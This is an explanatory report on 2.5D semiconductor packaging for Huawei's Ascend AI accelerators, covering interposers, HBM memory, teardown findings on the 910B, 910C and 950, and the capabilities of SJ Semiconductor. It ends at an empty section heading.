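# China's 2.5D packaging for Huawei Ascend accelerators

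## What is 2.5D packaging, and why does an AI accelerator need it?

2.5D packaging is a way to build one large chip from several pieces of silicon. The manufacturer sets the pieces side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries signals between them, then mounts the assembly on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the computer's main circuit board. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, usually use 2.5D packaging because it puts fast memory within millimetres of the computing circuits. The best-known version is CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. TSMC's product page, *CoWoS*, dates volume production to 2012.

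Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company, designs the Ascend line of accelerators. TSMC packaged the first generation. US rules then cut Huawei off from TSMC, and firms in China took over the packaging.

Packaging that uses an interposer is called 2.5D, rather than 3D, because the interposer has no functional circuits of its own, as Hou, Lee and colleagues explain in *Supercarrier Redistribution Layers to Realize Ultra Large 2.5D Wafer Scale Packaging*. In a fully three-dimensional chip, working circuits are stacked on top of other working circuits.

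### Logic dies, memory stacks and the wires between them

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, the disc (usually 300 mm across) on which factories print chips. The logic die in an accelerator does the arithmetic. It can't be larger than about 858 mm², the most a lithography machine can expose at once. The industry calls that area a reticle and uses it as a unit for measuring interposers, though TSMC's engineers count a reticle as 830 mm². A designer who wants more computing than one die can hold has to put two or more dies in the package.

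High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies on top of a base die that handles communication. DRAM is the same basic kind of memory that an ordinary computer uses. Copper-filled holes called through-silicon vias (TSVs) carry power and signals up through the stack. HBM4, a recent version of the standard, allows 4 to 16 layers of DRAM, according to JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards.

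Accelerators need this memory because they must fetch a lot of data to produce each new token (a word or part of one): the language model's weights and a stored record of the conversation so far. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) points out that the processor typically spends more time waiting for this data than computing with it. Huawei's Ascend 950PR and 950DT, both 2026 products, have the same compute die but different memory. The research group Epoch AI lists 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s for the PR and 144 GB at 4 TB/s for the DT, so reading the whole memory once would take the PR 80 milliseconds and the DT 36.

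HBM is fast mainly because its connection is wide. According to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*, a stack of the HBM3 generation has 1,024 data connections, each running at 6.4 gigabits per second. Together they carry about 819 GB/s. HBM4 doubles the number of connections to 2,048. Each stack also needs wires for power and control, and an accelerator may carry eight stacks.

Neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package substrate can fit so many wires in so little space. The joints between a die and an interposer are 30 to 60 µm apart (a human hair is roughly 70 µm thick). At a spacing of 40 µm, one square millimetre has room for 625 joints. The solder balls that connect one of TSMC's large test packages to the circuit board are 1 mm apart, so the same area has room for about one. The wires also have to be short because longer ones add delay and use more energy. HBM therefore sits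 right beside the logic die, usually along only two of its four edges, because the other two carry connections that leave the package.

The interposer is needed because HBM's interface is so wide, and memory with a different interface could do without it. JEDEC has been preparing a variant called SPHBM4, which puts the same DRAM dies on a new base die with fewer connections, so that the stack can sit on a standard organic substrate. For standard HBM, though, designers need 2.5D packaging or something very close to it.

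### From blank wafer to finished package

Outside analysts Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) describe TSMC's process for silicon interposers in detail in *AI Expansion*. *CoWoS Architecture Evolution for Next Generation HPC on 2.5D System in Package*, by TSMC's own engineers Hu, Liang and colleagues, outlines the same sequence.

An interposer starts as a blank silicon wafer about 775 µm thick. A chip factory etches narrow holes about 100 µm deep into it, lines them with an insulator and fills them with copper to make the TSVs, which at this stage don't reach the other side of the wafer. The factory then builds several levels of copper wiring on top, polishing each one flat before starting the next. The interposer contains no transistors, which is why Patel and his co-authors object to the common description of interposers as a "65 nm" product.

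Large interposers are harder to make. An interposer larger than one reticle needs several exposures, and the wires have to line up where the exposures meet. Hu and colleagues report that TSMC reached about 2,500 mm² by stitching four masks together. Making interposers even larger slows production and makes errors at the seams harder to control. Fewer also fit on each wafer, and each is more likely to contain a defect.

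The microbumps come next. These tiny copper pillars with solder caps will join the dies to the interposer. If their heights vary, some won't make contact. If they are very small and close together, solder can bridge two neighbours or leave a gap. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) predicts that solder bridges and gaps will become much more likely at spacings below 25 µm. Hybrid bonding avoids solder by pressing copper against copper, but it requires far more precision.

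Before assembly, the manufacturer tests the logic dies and HBM stacks and tries to use only "known good" ones. Skimping on these tests costs more than it saves, because one faulty die can make all the good ones in its package unusable. In *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for multi-die chips, the total cost of a package with 16 small dies was lowest when tests caught 95% of faults and highest when they caught only half, because so many assembled packages had to be scrapped.

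A machine then turns the dies face down and places them on the interposer, which is still part of a whole wafer, and an oven melts the solder. A die that lands slightly out of position can miss its contacts, but heat causes a more persistent problem. Silicon hardly expands when heated, while copper, resin and organic boards expand much more. A 50 mm length of silicon shrinks by about 31 µm as it cools from 260 °C to room temperature, while the same length of copper shrinks by nearly 200 µm. Because the materials are now joined, the assembly bends. Engineers call this warpage, and it recurs at almost every later step.

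Resin fills the narrow gap under the dies to protect the microbumps, and a second resin, the mould compound, encloses the dies from above. Both shrink as they harden. *Recent Advances in Performance-Driven Multiscale Strategies for Epoxy-Based Underfill Materials* describes a study of a related type of package, in which the warpage changed sharply once the resin was more than 90% cured. As the package cooled, it flattened and then bent the other way. A process engineer therefore can't simply measure the bend at one stage and compensate for it. Too much stress can also peel the resin away from the silicon or crack the solder joints.

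The wafer now goes face down, and grinding removes nearly seven-eighths of the interposer's thickness until the copper vias show through the back. Silicon this thin breaks easily, but Patel and colleagues think the dies and mould on the other side may stiffen the wafer enough for it to survive without extra support. Practice differs between firms. The Taiwanese packaging firm SPIL first glues the moulded wafer to a temporary support, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2016). The Chinese packaging firm SJ Semiconductor also uses temporary supports to reduce breakage, according to its half-year report, *2026年半年度报告* (2026).

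Once the vias are exposed, the manufacturer adds larger solder bumps to the back, cuts the wafer into separate modules and solders each module to a substrate. This joins a large, stiff piece of silicon to an organic substrate that expands much more when heated, and the mismatch grows with distance from the centre. *Floorplet* (2023) notes that the bumps at the edge of the interposer are the most likely to deform, and severe warpage can crack the dies or the substrate. Substrates may also arrive from the supplier slightly bent. Hou and colleagues list this joint among the hardest problems in 2.5D packaging, because it has to succeed almost every time.

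Next, the package gets either a metal lid, with a heat-conducting film between it and the dies, or a stiffening ring that leaves the dies bare so that a heat sink can touch them. Either way, the underside has to stay flat enough to solder to a circuit board. The package then goes through a final test. The packaging yield is the share of packages started that pass this test. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) models it as the success rate of joining dies to the interposer multiplied by that of joining the interposer to the substrate.

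One drawback of this sequence is that the expensive parts go in early. Silvestri, Alapati and Kelly (2016), in *TSV package architectures and trade-offs*, argue for mounting the bare interposer on its substrate first, adding some of the dies, testing, and adding the costly HBM only if everything works. All three worked for Amkor, a US packaging firm that already had this method in production, so they had some interest in recommending it. They also conceded its main weakness, which is that the interposer bends with the substrate, making it hard to place dies accurately. They judged the method suitable only for interposers up to about one reticle, and large accelerators now use bigger ones. Placing the dies while the interposer is still part of a flat wafer allows much bigger packages, but some faults are then found only after good logic dies and HBM can no longer be recovered.

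### Three kinds of interposer

The process above produces a silicon interposer, a single sheet of silicon under all the dies. It has the finest wiring, but TSMC limits its version, CoWoS-S, to 3.3 reticles, or about 2,700 mm².

An organic interposer replaces the silicon with copper lines in layers of polymer. It is more flexible than silicon and absorbs some of the stress between the dies and the substrate, but its wiring is coarser. Lines in TSMC's version, CoWoS-R, are at least 2 µm wide with 2 µm gaps, whereas lines on silicon can be narrower than 1 µm.

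The remaining option is the silicon bridge, a small piece of silicon wiring embedded under the edges of neighbouring dies, with cheaper material everywhere else. TSMC's CoWoS-L sets the bridges in a moulded interposer, and Intel's EMIB sets them in the substrate. In Hu and colleagues' test package, more than ten bridges connected three logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Small bridges are easier to make without defects than one huge sheet of silicon, and the manufacturer can discard defective ones before embedding them. *Advanced Electronic Packaging Technologies* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions some difficulties with bridges: each one has to be placed accurately, the surface around it has to be flat, and stress concentrates at its edges. The industry has accepted these difficulties for its largest packages, which reached 5.5 reticles at TSMC in 2026.

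### Who does which step

Making an accelerator normally involves several companies. A design firm designs the chip, and a foundry, a factory that makes chips to order, produces the logic dies. A memory maker produces the DRAM, stacks it into HBM, tests the stacks and ships them as finished components. The substrate usually comes from a specialist supplier.

The foundry or a packaging firm, also called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company), can do the assembly. Packaging firms often work on material that belongs to someone else. SJ Semiconductor, for instance, charges a fee to process wafers that its customers supply.

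A silicon interposer is part of the package, but making one takes the etching, copper plating and lithography of a chip factory. Patel and colleagues say this is why leading foundries tend to do 2.5D packaging in-house, while packaging firms such as Amkor and Taiwan's ASE have to buy interposers from a foundry such as UMC. Amkor receives them as full-thickness wafers with the vias still buried and thins them itself, according to Chip Scale Review (2024). A packaging firm therefore can't offer 2.5D packaging with a silicon interposer unless it has a foundry to buy interposers from or the equipment to make its own.

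TSMC remains by far the largest supplier. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, cites forecasts of about 170,000 wafers a month at TSMC in 2027, compared with 80,000 at ASE (including SPIL), Amkor and other outside firms by the end of that year.

Huawei's supply chain has to fill the same roles with Chinese companies. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, has long known the technique. TSMC's chronicle of CoWoS products lists HiSilicon's Hi1616 processor under 2014. SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes logic dies for Huawei, but US export controls limit it to older equipment than TSMC's. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its HBM production, which at the start of 2026 was still too small to supply hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips.

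## How were Ascend chips packaged before and after Huawei lost TSMC?

Huawei launched its first Ascend accelerator for data centres, the Ascend 910, in 2019, when it could still order from TSMC. It could not use TSMC's packaging lines for the accelerators that followed (the 910B, the 910C and the two versions of the 950). Officially, it could not use TSMC's logic dies either, but many of these later accelerators contained them.

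### The Ascend 910 and the 2020 cutoff

The most exact description of the 910's package is in *DaVinci*, a set of conference slides by its designers at Huawei (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019). *DaVinci* gives the area of all eight dies. The compute die, Vitruvian, is 456 mm², and the input/output die, Nimbus, is 168 mm². The four HBM stacks are 96 mm² each, and the two dummy dies are 110 mm² each. Together they cover 1,228 mm². The interposer has to be at least that large, or about 1.4 reticles, so even the first Ascend package needed one too big for a single exposure.

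The dummy dies make up nearly a fifth of the silicon. Liao and colleagues explained that these dies keep the package mechanically uniform. Without them, parts of the interposer would carry only resin, and the assembly would probably bend unevenly as it cooled.

Huawei's slides list the memory as HBM 2.0, with a bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart and sells its findings, also lists HBM2, with a capacity of 32 GB. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* calls it HBM2E, a later and faster version, but that looks like a mistake, since the designers and TechInsights agree on HBM2. Liao and colleagues didn't name the memory's manufacturer.

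It's well established that TSMC made the compute die. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* identifies TSMC's N7+ process in a die from a Huawei accelerator card. It's fairly safe to infer that TSMC also did the packaging, but the evidence is indirect because Liao and colleagues didn't name the assembler either. According to Chips and Cheese's *Huawei's Kunpeng 920 and TaiShan v110 CPU Architecture*, Huawei used TSMC's CoWoS for the Kunpeng 920, a server processor launched the same year as the Ascend 910. HiSilicon had by then been a CoWoS customer for about five years, and it would have had little reason to send TSMC's dies elsewhere for a step that TSMC did better than anyone.

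TechInsights compared two packaged versions of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 server processor in *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis* and found that they contained the same dies, but that firms in different countries had packaged them with different technologies. The public summary doesn't name the countries or the firms. If one version used TSMC's CoWoS, then Huawei had at some point found another firm, outside Taiwan, that could connect the same dies in a different way. Huawei would later need to do the same for Ascend, although a server processor without HBM is easier to package.

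In 2019, Huawei was considering larger packages. A slide by Liao and colleagues sketches a future training chip with two compute dies, an input/output die and 12 HBM2E stacks on one interposer, with extra memory dies stacked underneath the compute dies. The 910 had four HBM stacks, and the 910C, Huawei's most capable accelerator in 2025, has eight.

TSMC produced the Vitruvian die from 2019 until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. The arrangement with TSMC ended on 15 September 2020. After that date, TSMC needed a licence from the US Department of Commerce to ship any chip to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*. Washington could impose this on a Taiwanese company because TSMC's factories depend on American equipment. Huawei lost the logic dies and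 the packaging at the same time and had to replace both.

### The 910B and the dies from an intermediary

Huawei needed at least two years to redesign the 910 and have the new version, the 910B, made in China, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The 910B has fewer AI cores than the original. CSET said Huawei may have kept the die at a similar size and had to switch off cores because of defects, or it may have shrunk the die to fit more on each of SMIC's scarce wafers.

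Photographs of the dies count against the second explanation. The 910B's compute die measures 21.32 by 31.22 mm, according to Tom's Hardware's report on images by the chip photographer Kurnalsalts. That is about 666 mm², or 46% more than the 910's, and almost all of the growth is in width. The die has 25 visible cores instead of 32. According to Tom's Hardware, the most likely reason for the larger die is that SMIC's 7 nm-class process fits fewer transistors into the same area. The 910C contains two of these dies and uses 24 cores on each. One of the 25 cores therefore seems to be a spare, which would let Huawei use a die with one defective core.

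In October 2024, TechInsights opened a 910B and found a die made by TSMC, although outside observers had assumed that SMIC made all of the chip's dies. TSMC and Huawei both denied having worked together in recent years, and Tom's Hardware raised the possibility that TSMC had shipped the chips before the sanctions took effect. But Huawei began the 910B redesign because it had lost TSMC, so TSMC is unlikely to have been making the chip before September 2020.

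The better-supported explanation is that another company placed the order. A foundry may not know whose product its dies will end up in, so an intermediary can submit a design as its own and pass the dies on. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*, names Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, as the intermediary. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo after the discovery. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Huawei obtained two million dies through shell companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) puts the total above 2.9 million and calls the shipments a violation of export controls.

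Huawei's stock from TSMC consisted of bare dies. Patel, Kourabi and their co-authors, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, note that Huawei could put them into either a 910B or a 910C. That wouldn't be possible if they were already mounted on interposers with their memory. The HBM also reached Huawei separately, from different companies. The TSMC dies therefore needed as much packaging work as the dies from SMIC, and because TSMC couldn't legally do that work for Huawei, it almost certainly took place in China. The stock relieved Huawei's shortage of logic dies for about two years, but if anything it increased the load on Chinese packaging lines, because there were more dies to package.

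The 910B was probably a fairly manageable first product for those lines. In Huawei's figures for the 910C, each compute die has four memory stacks. If the 910B has the same arrangement and its stacks are about as large as those in the 910, the silicon on its interposer totals roughly 1,050 mm². That is less than in the package TSMC's customers could buy in 2019.

### What the teardowns of the 910C found

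The 910C puts two of the large compute dies into one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow, describes two identical dies and eight 16 GB memory stacks. Total memory bandwidth is 3.2 TB/s, half of it for each die. The paper settled a small dispute over the number of compute dies, since Tom's Hardware had described the 910C as having only one.

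TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses. The findings became public in October, when Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had opened several samples and concluded that TSMC made the compute dies. According to the longer version of Bloomberg's text, reposted as *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*, the memory was HBM2E, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another.

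Huawei's figures are consistent with this identification of the memory. Eight stacks sharing 3.2 TB/s provide 400 GB/s each. A standard stack has 1,024 data connections, so each connection carries about 3.1 gigabits per second, roughly half the speed of HBM3.

Physical examination is the strongest kind of evidence available about these chips, but it covers only the samples that TechInsights opened, so it doesn't show what share of all 910Cs have TSMC dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues include dies from both TSMC and SMIC in their production estimates. *Ascend 910*, a technical reference page on the Ascend family, attributes the 910C's dies to SMIC's second-generation 7 nm-class process and doesn't mention TSMC. That isn't true of every 910C, though it may well be true of some. The mix has probably changed since the teardowns. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock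 to run out within nine months, so a 910C from late 2026 is more likely to contain SMIC dies.

The assembler had to handle memory stacks from two manufacturers in the same product. HBM2E is a standard, so the stacks should be electrically interchangeable, but they may differ slightly in height or in how they respond to heat. An assembler would normally run trials with each before using it in volume.

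Both Korean memory manufacturers said they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news. Huawei could still accumulate Samsung's HBM through other Chinese buyers until the US restricted HBM sales to all of China in December 2024. The restriction applied to HBM sold by itself, so a chip that already contained HBM could still go to China if its computing power was low enough. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes how companies used this gap. CoAsia, Samsung's distributor for the region, supplied HBM2E to Faraday, a chip-design services firm, which had SPIL package it next to a cheap logic die.

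Patel and colleagues call the resulting chips non-functional and regard them as a way to carry memory into China. Using that memory in an Ascend would have required removing the stacks from their first interposer and mounting them on a second one. This involves reheating the solder, which again risks damaging an expensive part. Patel and colleagues believe this trade stopped after they publicised it, though other smuggling may continue.

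### One interposer or two?

Zuo and colleagues mention an "on-package interconnect" between the 910C's compute dies but don't describe its physical structure. To connect the dies, the assembler could set both of them and all eight memory stacks on one large interposer. Or it could build two modules, each with one compute die and four stacks on its own interposer, and solder both modules to a shared substrate.

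Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI chips and export controls, argued in a series of posts on X that the 910C contains two modules. Citing the technology site Wccftech, the market research firm TrendForce reported his view that the chip has two silicon interposers connected by an organic substrate. *Inside Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip*, from Open Source Linux, is a translated and expanded version that describes the same layout. In it, Heim estimates that the dies exchange data 10 to 20 times more slowly than they would in Nvidia's packages. Both articles report Heim's judgement second-hand, so they don't independently confirm the layout.

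The estimate makes sense physically. In a two-module package, a signal from one compute die must travel down through its interposer, across the substrate and up through the other interposer. The substrate's wiring is coarser, so far fewer connections fit along the edge where the modules meet.

Huawei later reported that the two dies exchange up to 540 GB/s, or 270 GB/s in each direction (Zuo et al.). *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for Huawei's large systems, gives the same total. If Heim's ratio is right, an equivalent link in an Nvidia package would carry between 5 and 11 TB/s.

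To software, a 910C behaves more like two chips than one. Each die can read all 64 GB of its own memory in 40 milliseconds, at 1.6 TB/s, but would take nearly 240 milliseconds to read the other die's 64 GB, at 270 GB/s. The connection between the dies is not much faster than each die's 196 GB/s connection to the network that links hundreds of Ascends. When Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a model made of many specialised parts called experts, they therefore placed one expert on each of 320 dies instead of treating the two dies in a package as a unit.

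The slow link is what one would expect from Heim's layout with two interposers, but it doesn't prove that layout. Because the stockpiled dies fit both the 910B and the 910C, the 910C has to connect them through whatever ports the die already had. If Huawei designed the die to work alone, without a wide port for connecting to a second die, the link would be slow even on a shared interposer.

Size is another reason to think Heim is right. Assuming again that a stack takes up 96 mm², two compute dies and eight stacks cover about 2,100 mm², so a shared interposer would have to span at least 2.4 reticles, while two separate interposers would need only about 1.2 each. A Chinese assembler that had learned to package the 910B could make nearly the same module twice and avoid the much harder large interposer. It could also test each module before joining them, so a defect in one interposer would waste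 one compute die and four stacks instead of two dies and eight stacks. On balance, the two-module layout seems likely, perhaps very likely. A cross-section of the package would show which layout Huawei used. TechInsights has analysed the packaging of the 910B and the components of the 910C, but released the 910C results only to subscribers.

The little evidence available on packaging yield also concerns the 910C. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that about 75% of the chips survive packaging. If all the losses came from the two modules and nobody tested them before pairing, about 87% of modules would have to work (0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.75). The claim dates from early in the 910C's production, so later batches may have done better.

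Production of the 910C continued after its successor arrived. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use its remaining Samsung memory in more 910Cs during 2026, because the older stacks don't suit the 950DT's design. As a result, Chinese assemblers have had to package two generations at once.

### The Ascend 950: smaller dies and two kinds of memory

The 950 is a new design that does not reuse the 910B's die. Huawei announced both versions, the 950PR and the 950DT, in September 2025. According to the *Ascend 910* page, which draws on Huawei's white paper for the chip, each package has two compute dies and two input/output dies. The PR adds HiBL 1.0 memory and the DT adds HiZQ 2.0, both of which Huawei describes as its own HBM.

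Epoch AI puts each of the new compute dies at about 400 mm², down from about 665 mm² in the 910C, and thinks the likely reason is yield. Huawei could build many 910Cs from TSMC's dies, but for the 950 it depends much more on SMIC, whose process produces more defects. In the simplest model, the share of good dies is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. Suppose, for illustration, D is 0.2 per square centimetre. About 26% of the 665 mm² dies would then be free of defects, compared with 45% of the 400 mm² dies. More of the small dies also fit on a wafer, about 177 instead of 106 if one ignores the waste at the edge, so a wafer would yield roughly 79 good small dies or 28 good large ones.

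The real difference is probably smaller, since Huawei can sell a die with some faulty cores switched off. It offers the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 working cores, and the 950PR with 32 or 28. The smaller dies still have a clear advantage, and they help with packaging too. The two compute dies now take up about 800 mm² instead of 1,330, so any interposer beneath them can be smaller. However, the separate input/output dies add more parts to place and join.

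Huawei gave up some computing power in exchange. In 16-bit arithmetic, which is commonly used for training, the best 950DT reaches 547 trillion operations per second, compared with 752 trillion for the 910C. The 950 compensates with 8-bit and 4-bit formats that the 910C's hardware doesn't support directly.

The two compute dies also appear to work together much more closely than before. The white paper describes a 128 MB cache (a small, fast memory) that both dies share, with the hardware keeping the data consistent between them. Each die would regularly need data from the other's half of the cache, and a link like the 910C's would often leave it waiting. It's therefore reasonable to guess that the dies have a much denser connection, either on a common interposer or through a silicon bridge. Huawei hasn't confirmed this. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*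 pointed out that when Huawei announced the 950, it didn't disclose the chip's packaging, its foundry or how it made the memory.

### Is the 950PR's memory really HBM?

Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR's memory is HBM. A purported image of the chip shows two compute dies in the centre, with what seem to be the input/output dies on either side. Large modules that look like memory sit above and below. Epoch AI judges that these modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM, and thinks they are more like LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory that phones use.

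Two other facts support the image, which would be weak evidence by itself because its origin is uncertain. The 950PR's memory has the same capacity as the 910C's but only half the bandwidth. Huawei was also already mass-producing the 950PR in the first quarter of 2026, when CXMT made plenty of LPDDR and very little HBM.

The number of wires also makes the idea plausible. At 8.5 gigabits per second, a common speed for recent LPDDR, about 1,500 data connections would provide the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s. The 910C's eight HBM stacks have 8,192. A good organic substrate could plausibly carry 1,500 connections over a few centimetres, but 8,192 need an interposer.

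Huawei's own labeling, however, is some evidence that HiBL 1.0 is HBM. The company calls it a type of HBM and lists HBM in the specifications of the Atlas 350, an accelerator card that uses the 950PR and went on sale in March 2026. But a company can use that name for memory that doesn't follow the JEDEC standard. Epoch AI also leaves open the possibility that CXMT designed a custom memory for Huawei, somewhere between the two types. Any estimate of the 950PR's packaging needs should allow for that.

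If Epoch AI is right, the 950PR doesn't need an interposer for its memory. It may still need a dense connection between its compute dies, but a silicon bridge or an interposer not much larger than the dies might be enough for that. The 950DT needs full 2.5D packaging, with HBM stacks beside the compute dies. The two chips could therefore have very different interposer needs despite having the same logic. About half of the Ascends in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 are 950PRs, so the difference would have a large effect on total demand for interposers in China.

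The cheaper version of the 950PR has 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s, exactly seven-eighths of the full version's capacity and bandwidth. That would fit a design with eight equal blocks of memory, in which Huawei can switch off one faulty block or connection and still sell the package. The 950DT comes with 144 GB or 96 GB, but both versions have 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Removing a stack would have lowered the bandwidth, so the smaller version probably has the same number of stacks with fewer layers in each, perhaps 8 instead of 12.

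A teardown could check all of this, but the evidence so far comes from specifications and that one image. SemiAnalysis's 2026 teardown covers a related chip, the Kirin 9030 Pro, which is a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's N+3 process. Epoch AI says the 950's compute dies use the same process. The teardown is useful evidence about SMIC's transistors, but a phone processor can't show how Huawei connects the dies in an accelerator.

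### Who assembles the chips?

TSMC very likely packaged the original 910, since it was the foundry and HiSilicon's other CoWoS products came from there. China is by far the most likely place of assembly for the later chips, because TSMC couldn't legally package for Huawei after September 2020 and the bare dies and HBM, which were stockpiled separately, still had to be assembled. Neither Huawei's papers nor the public summaries of TechInsights' teardowns name the company that does this.

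Accounts of the supply chain mention several companies that have no documented part in that final assembly. SPIL packaged Samsung's memory for Faraday, according to SemiAnalysis, but next to a throwaway logic die, not an Ascend. JCET and Tongfu, two of China's largest packaging firms, are building capacity to make the through-silicon vias in CXMT's memory and to stack the layers, according to Patel and colleagues. That makes them prospective suppliers of HBM stacks, but it isn't evidence that they place those stacks beside Ascend's compute dies, which is a separate process done on a different production line.

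SJ Semiconductor is a plausible candidate for that job because it processes customers' own wafers, which would suit a company with a large stock of dies from elsewhere. This is an inference from what the firm does, not from a record of an order from Huawei.

Huawei may also want to package its chips itself. Patel and his co-authors believe that it aims to own the production of its logic dies, memory and packaging, and that it already runs chip factories through affiliated companies. They give much more detail about the factories than about any packaging line, so the idea that Huawei packages its own chips is for now closer to rumour than to inference.

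## What can SJ Semiconductor make?

SJ Semiconductor, based in Jiangyin near Shanghai, mass-produces packages with silicon interposers of up to about three reticles. That is probably large enough for every Ascend Huawei has sold. The company has also developed a process for packages twice that size, but hasn't yet reported a customer's product that uses it.

SJ Semiconductor has little competition at home. The consultancy CIC (灼识咨询) calculated that the company received about 85% of mainland China's revenue from 2.5D packaging in 2024. *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025), a report from the broker Huaan Securities, quotes the figure from the company's listing prospectus, a document meant to sell shares. The figure also measures revenue rather than packages, and it probably excludes chip companies that package their own chips. Still, even a sizeable error would leave SJ Semiconductor far ahead.

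### From joint venture to listed company

SMIC and the packaging firm JCET set up SJ Semiconductor as a joint venture in 2014. It started with bumping, the growing of tiny metal contacts on finished wafers, and was the first company in mainland China to offer this for 14 nm chips. Because it worked on whole wafers from the start, it adopted the cleanliness standards and production methods of a chip factory. This later helped with interposers, which need much the same equipment.

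In 2021, the year after the US put SJ Semiconductor (盛合晶微) on its Entity List, SMIC sold its 55.87% stake in the company for $397 million, which implies a value of about $710 million for the whole company. SJ Semiconductor's listing announcement, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2026), gives 21 April 2026 as the first day of trading in Shanghai. At the issue price, the company was worth RMB 36.7 billion, or roughly $5 billion, although investors had put in a lot of new money since 2021.

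No shareholder controls SJ Semiconductor now. The largest, an industrial fund from the city of Wuxi, held 10.89% before the listing. Each of the five largest shareholders appoints one of the nine directors. Huawei therefore has no obvious way to reserve the company's lines except by ordering more than anyone else.

SJ Semiconductor's multi-die packaging business brought in RMB 86 million in 2022, when the company was still setting up and testing the packaging. According to 陈 and 李, revenue from it rose to RMB 745 million in 2023 and RMB 2.08 billion in 2024, and was RMB 1.78 billion in the first half of 2025. Its share of the company's sales rose from 5% to 56%. These figures include some packages other than 2.5D, such as stacked packages for phones, and exclude the value of the wafers that customers supply.

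To grow, the company spent RMB 12.3 billion on plant, equipment and other long-term assets between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025, nearly as much as its total revenue of RMB 12.6 billion. It lost RMB 329 million in 2022 but made a profit of RMB 435 million in the first half of 2025.

### What it makes in volume

SJ Semiconductor sells its multi-die packaging under the SmartPoser brand, launched in 2019. The table compares the versions most relevant to accelerators with the limits of TSMC's CoWoS. The SmartPoser specifications and stages come from the company's half-year report for 2026.

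| SmartPoser version | How it connects the dies | Stage in mid-2026 | Limits | TSMC's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si | Silicon interposer | Large-scale mass production | About 3 reticles, more than 10 dies | CoWoS-S, 3.3 reticles |
| RDL | Organic interposer | Small trial runs | 2 µm lines and gaps, 6 metal layers | CoWoS-R, 2 µm lines and gaps |
| BD | Silicon bridges in a moulded interposer | Full process validated | 6 reticles in development | CoWoS-L, 5.5 reticles |
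| 3DIC-BP | Dies stacked on microbumps | Large-scale mass production | Bumps 20 µm apart or closer | Not part of CoWoS |
| 3DIC-HB | Dies stacked by hybrid bonding | Full process validated | Contacts 10 µm apart or closer | Not part of CoWoS |

Three reticles cover about 2,500 mm², the area of a square 50 mm on each side. SJ Semiconductor can mount a module of that size on a substrate 75 mm square or slightly larger. The bumps under the module can be as little as 130 µm apart, so about 148,000 fit. The company makes these large interposers by joining the patterns of several masks, as TSMC does.

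To reduce warpage, SJ Semiconductor adjusts how much of the interposer the dies cover, much as Huawei did with the dummy dies in the original Ascend 910. After grinding the back of the interposer, the company polishes the exposed copper vias level with the surface to create a flat base for the next layers.

All the known Ascend packages should fit within three reticles. Even a 910C would need only about 2,100 mm² if all its dies shared one interposer. The size of the 950DT's interposer isn't public, but its two compute dies and its memory stacks, if it has eight, would cover roughly 1,600 mm². That would leave more than 900 mm² for the input/output dies and the gaps.

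But the company may have much more experience with smaller interposers. One of its research projects aims to make the process for interposers of up to two reticles mature enough for volume production. Another is developing very large interposers with better yields and lower costs. Both were in trial production in mid-2026. They may be improved versions of processes that already run in volume, so they don't disprove the three-reticle figure. However, they suggest that in 2025 a 910C with two interposers of about 1.2 reticles each would have been much easier for SJ Semiconductor to make than one with a single interposer of 2.4 reticles. This is modest further evidence that the 910C contains two modules.

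Bump spacing is harder to compare. SJ Semiconductor can make microbumps 12 µm wide and 20 µm apart in volume, or 2,500 per square millimetre. Joints in existing 2.5D packages are mostly 30 to 60 µm apart, so the company seems able to space bumps more closely than most of these packages do. But the 20 µm figure is for making bumps on a wafer, and joining two pieces of silicon at that spacing is harder. The company reports mass production at 20 µm or less for dies stacked on top of one another, but it doesn't list a spacing for the microbumps in its 2.5D packages. Another of its projects, still being tested, aims to reduce that spacing.

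### Organic interposers and silicon bridges

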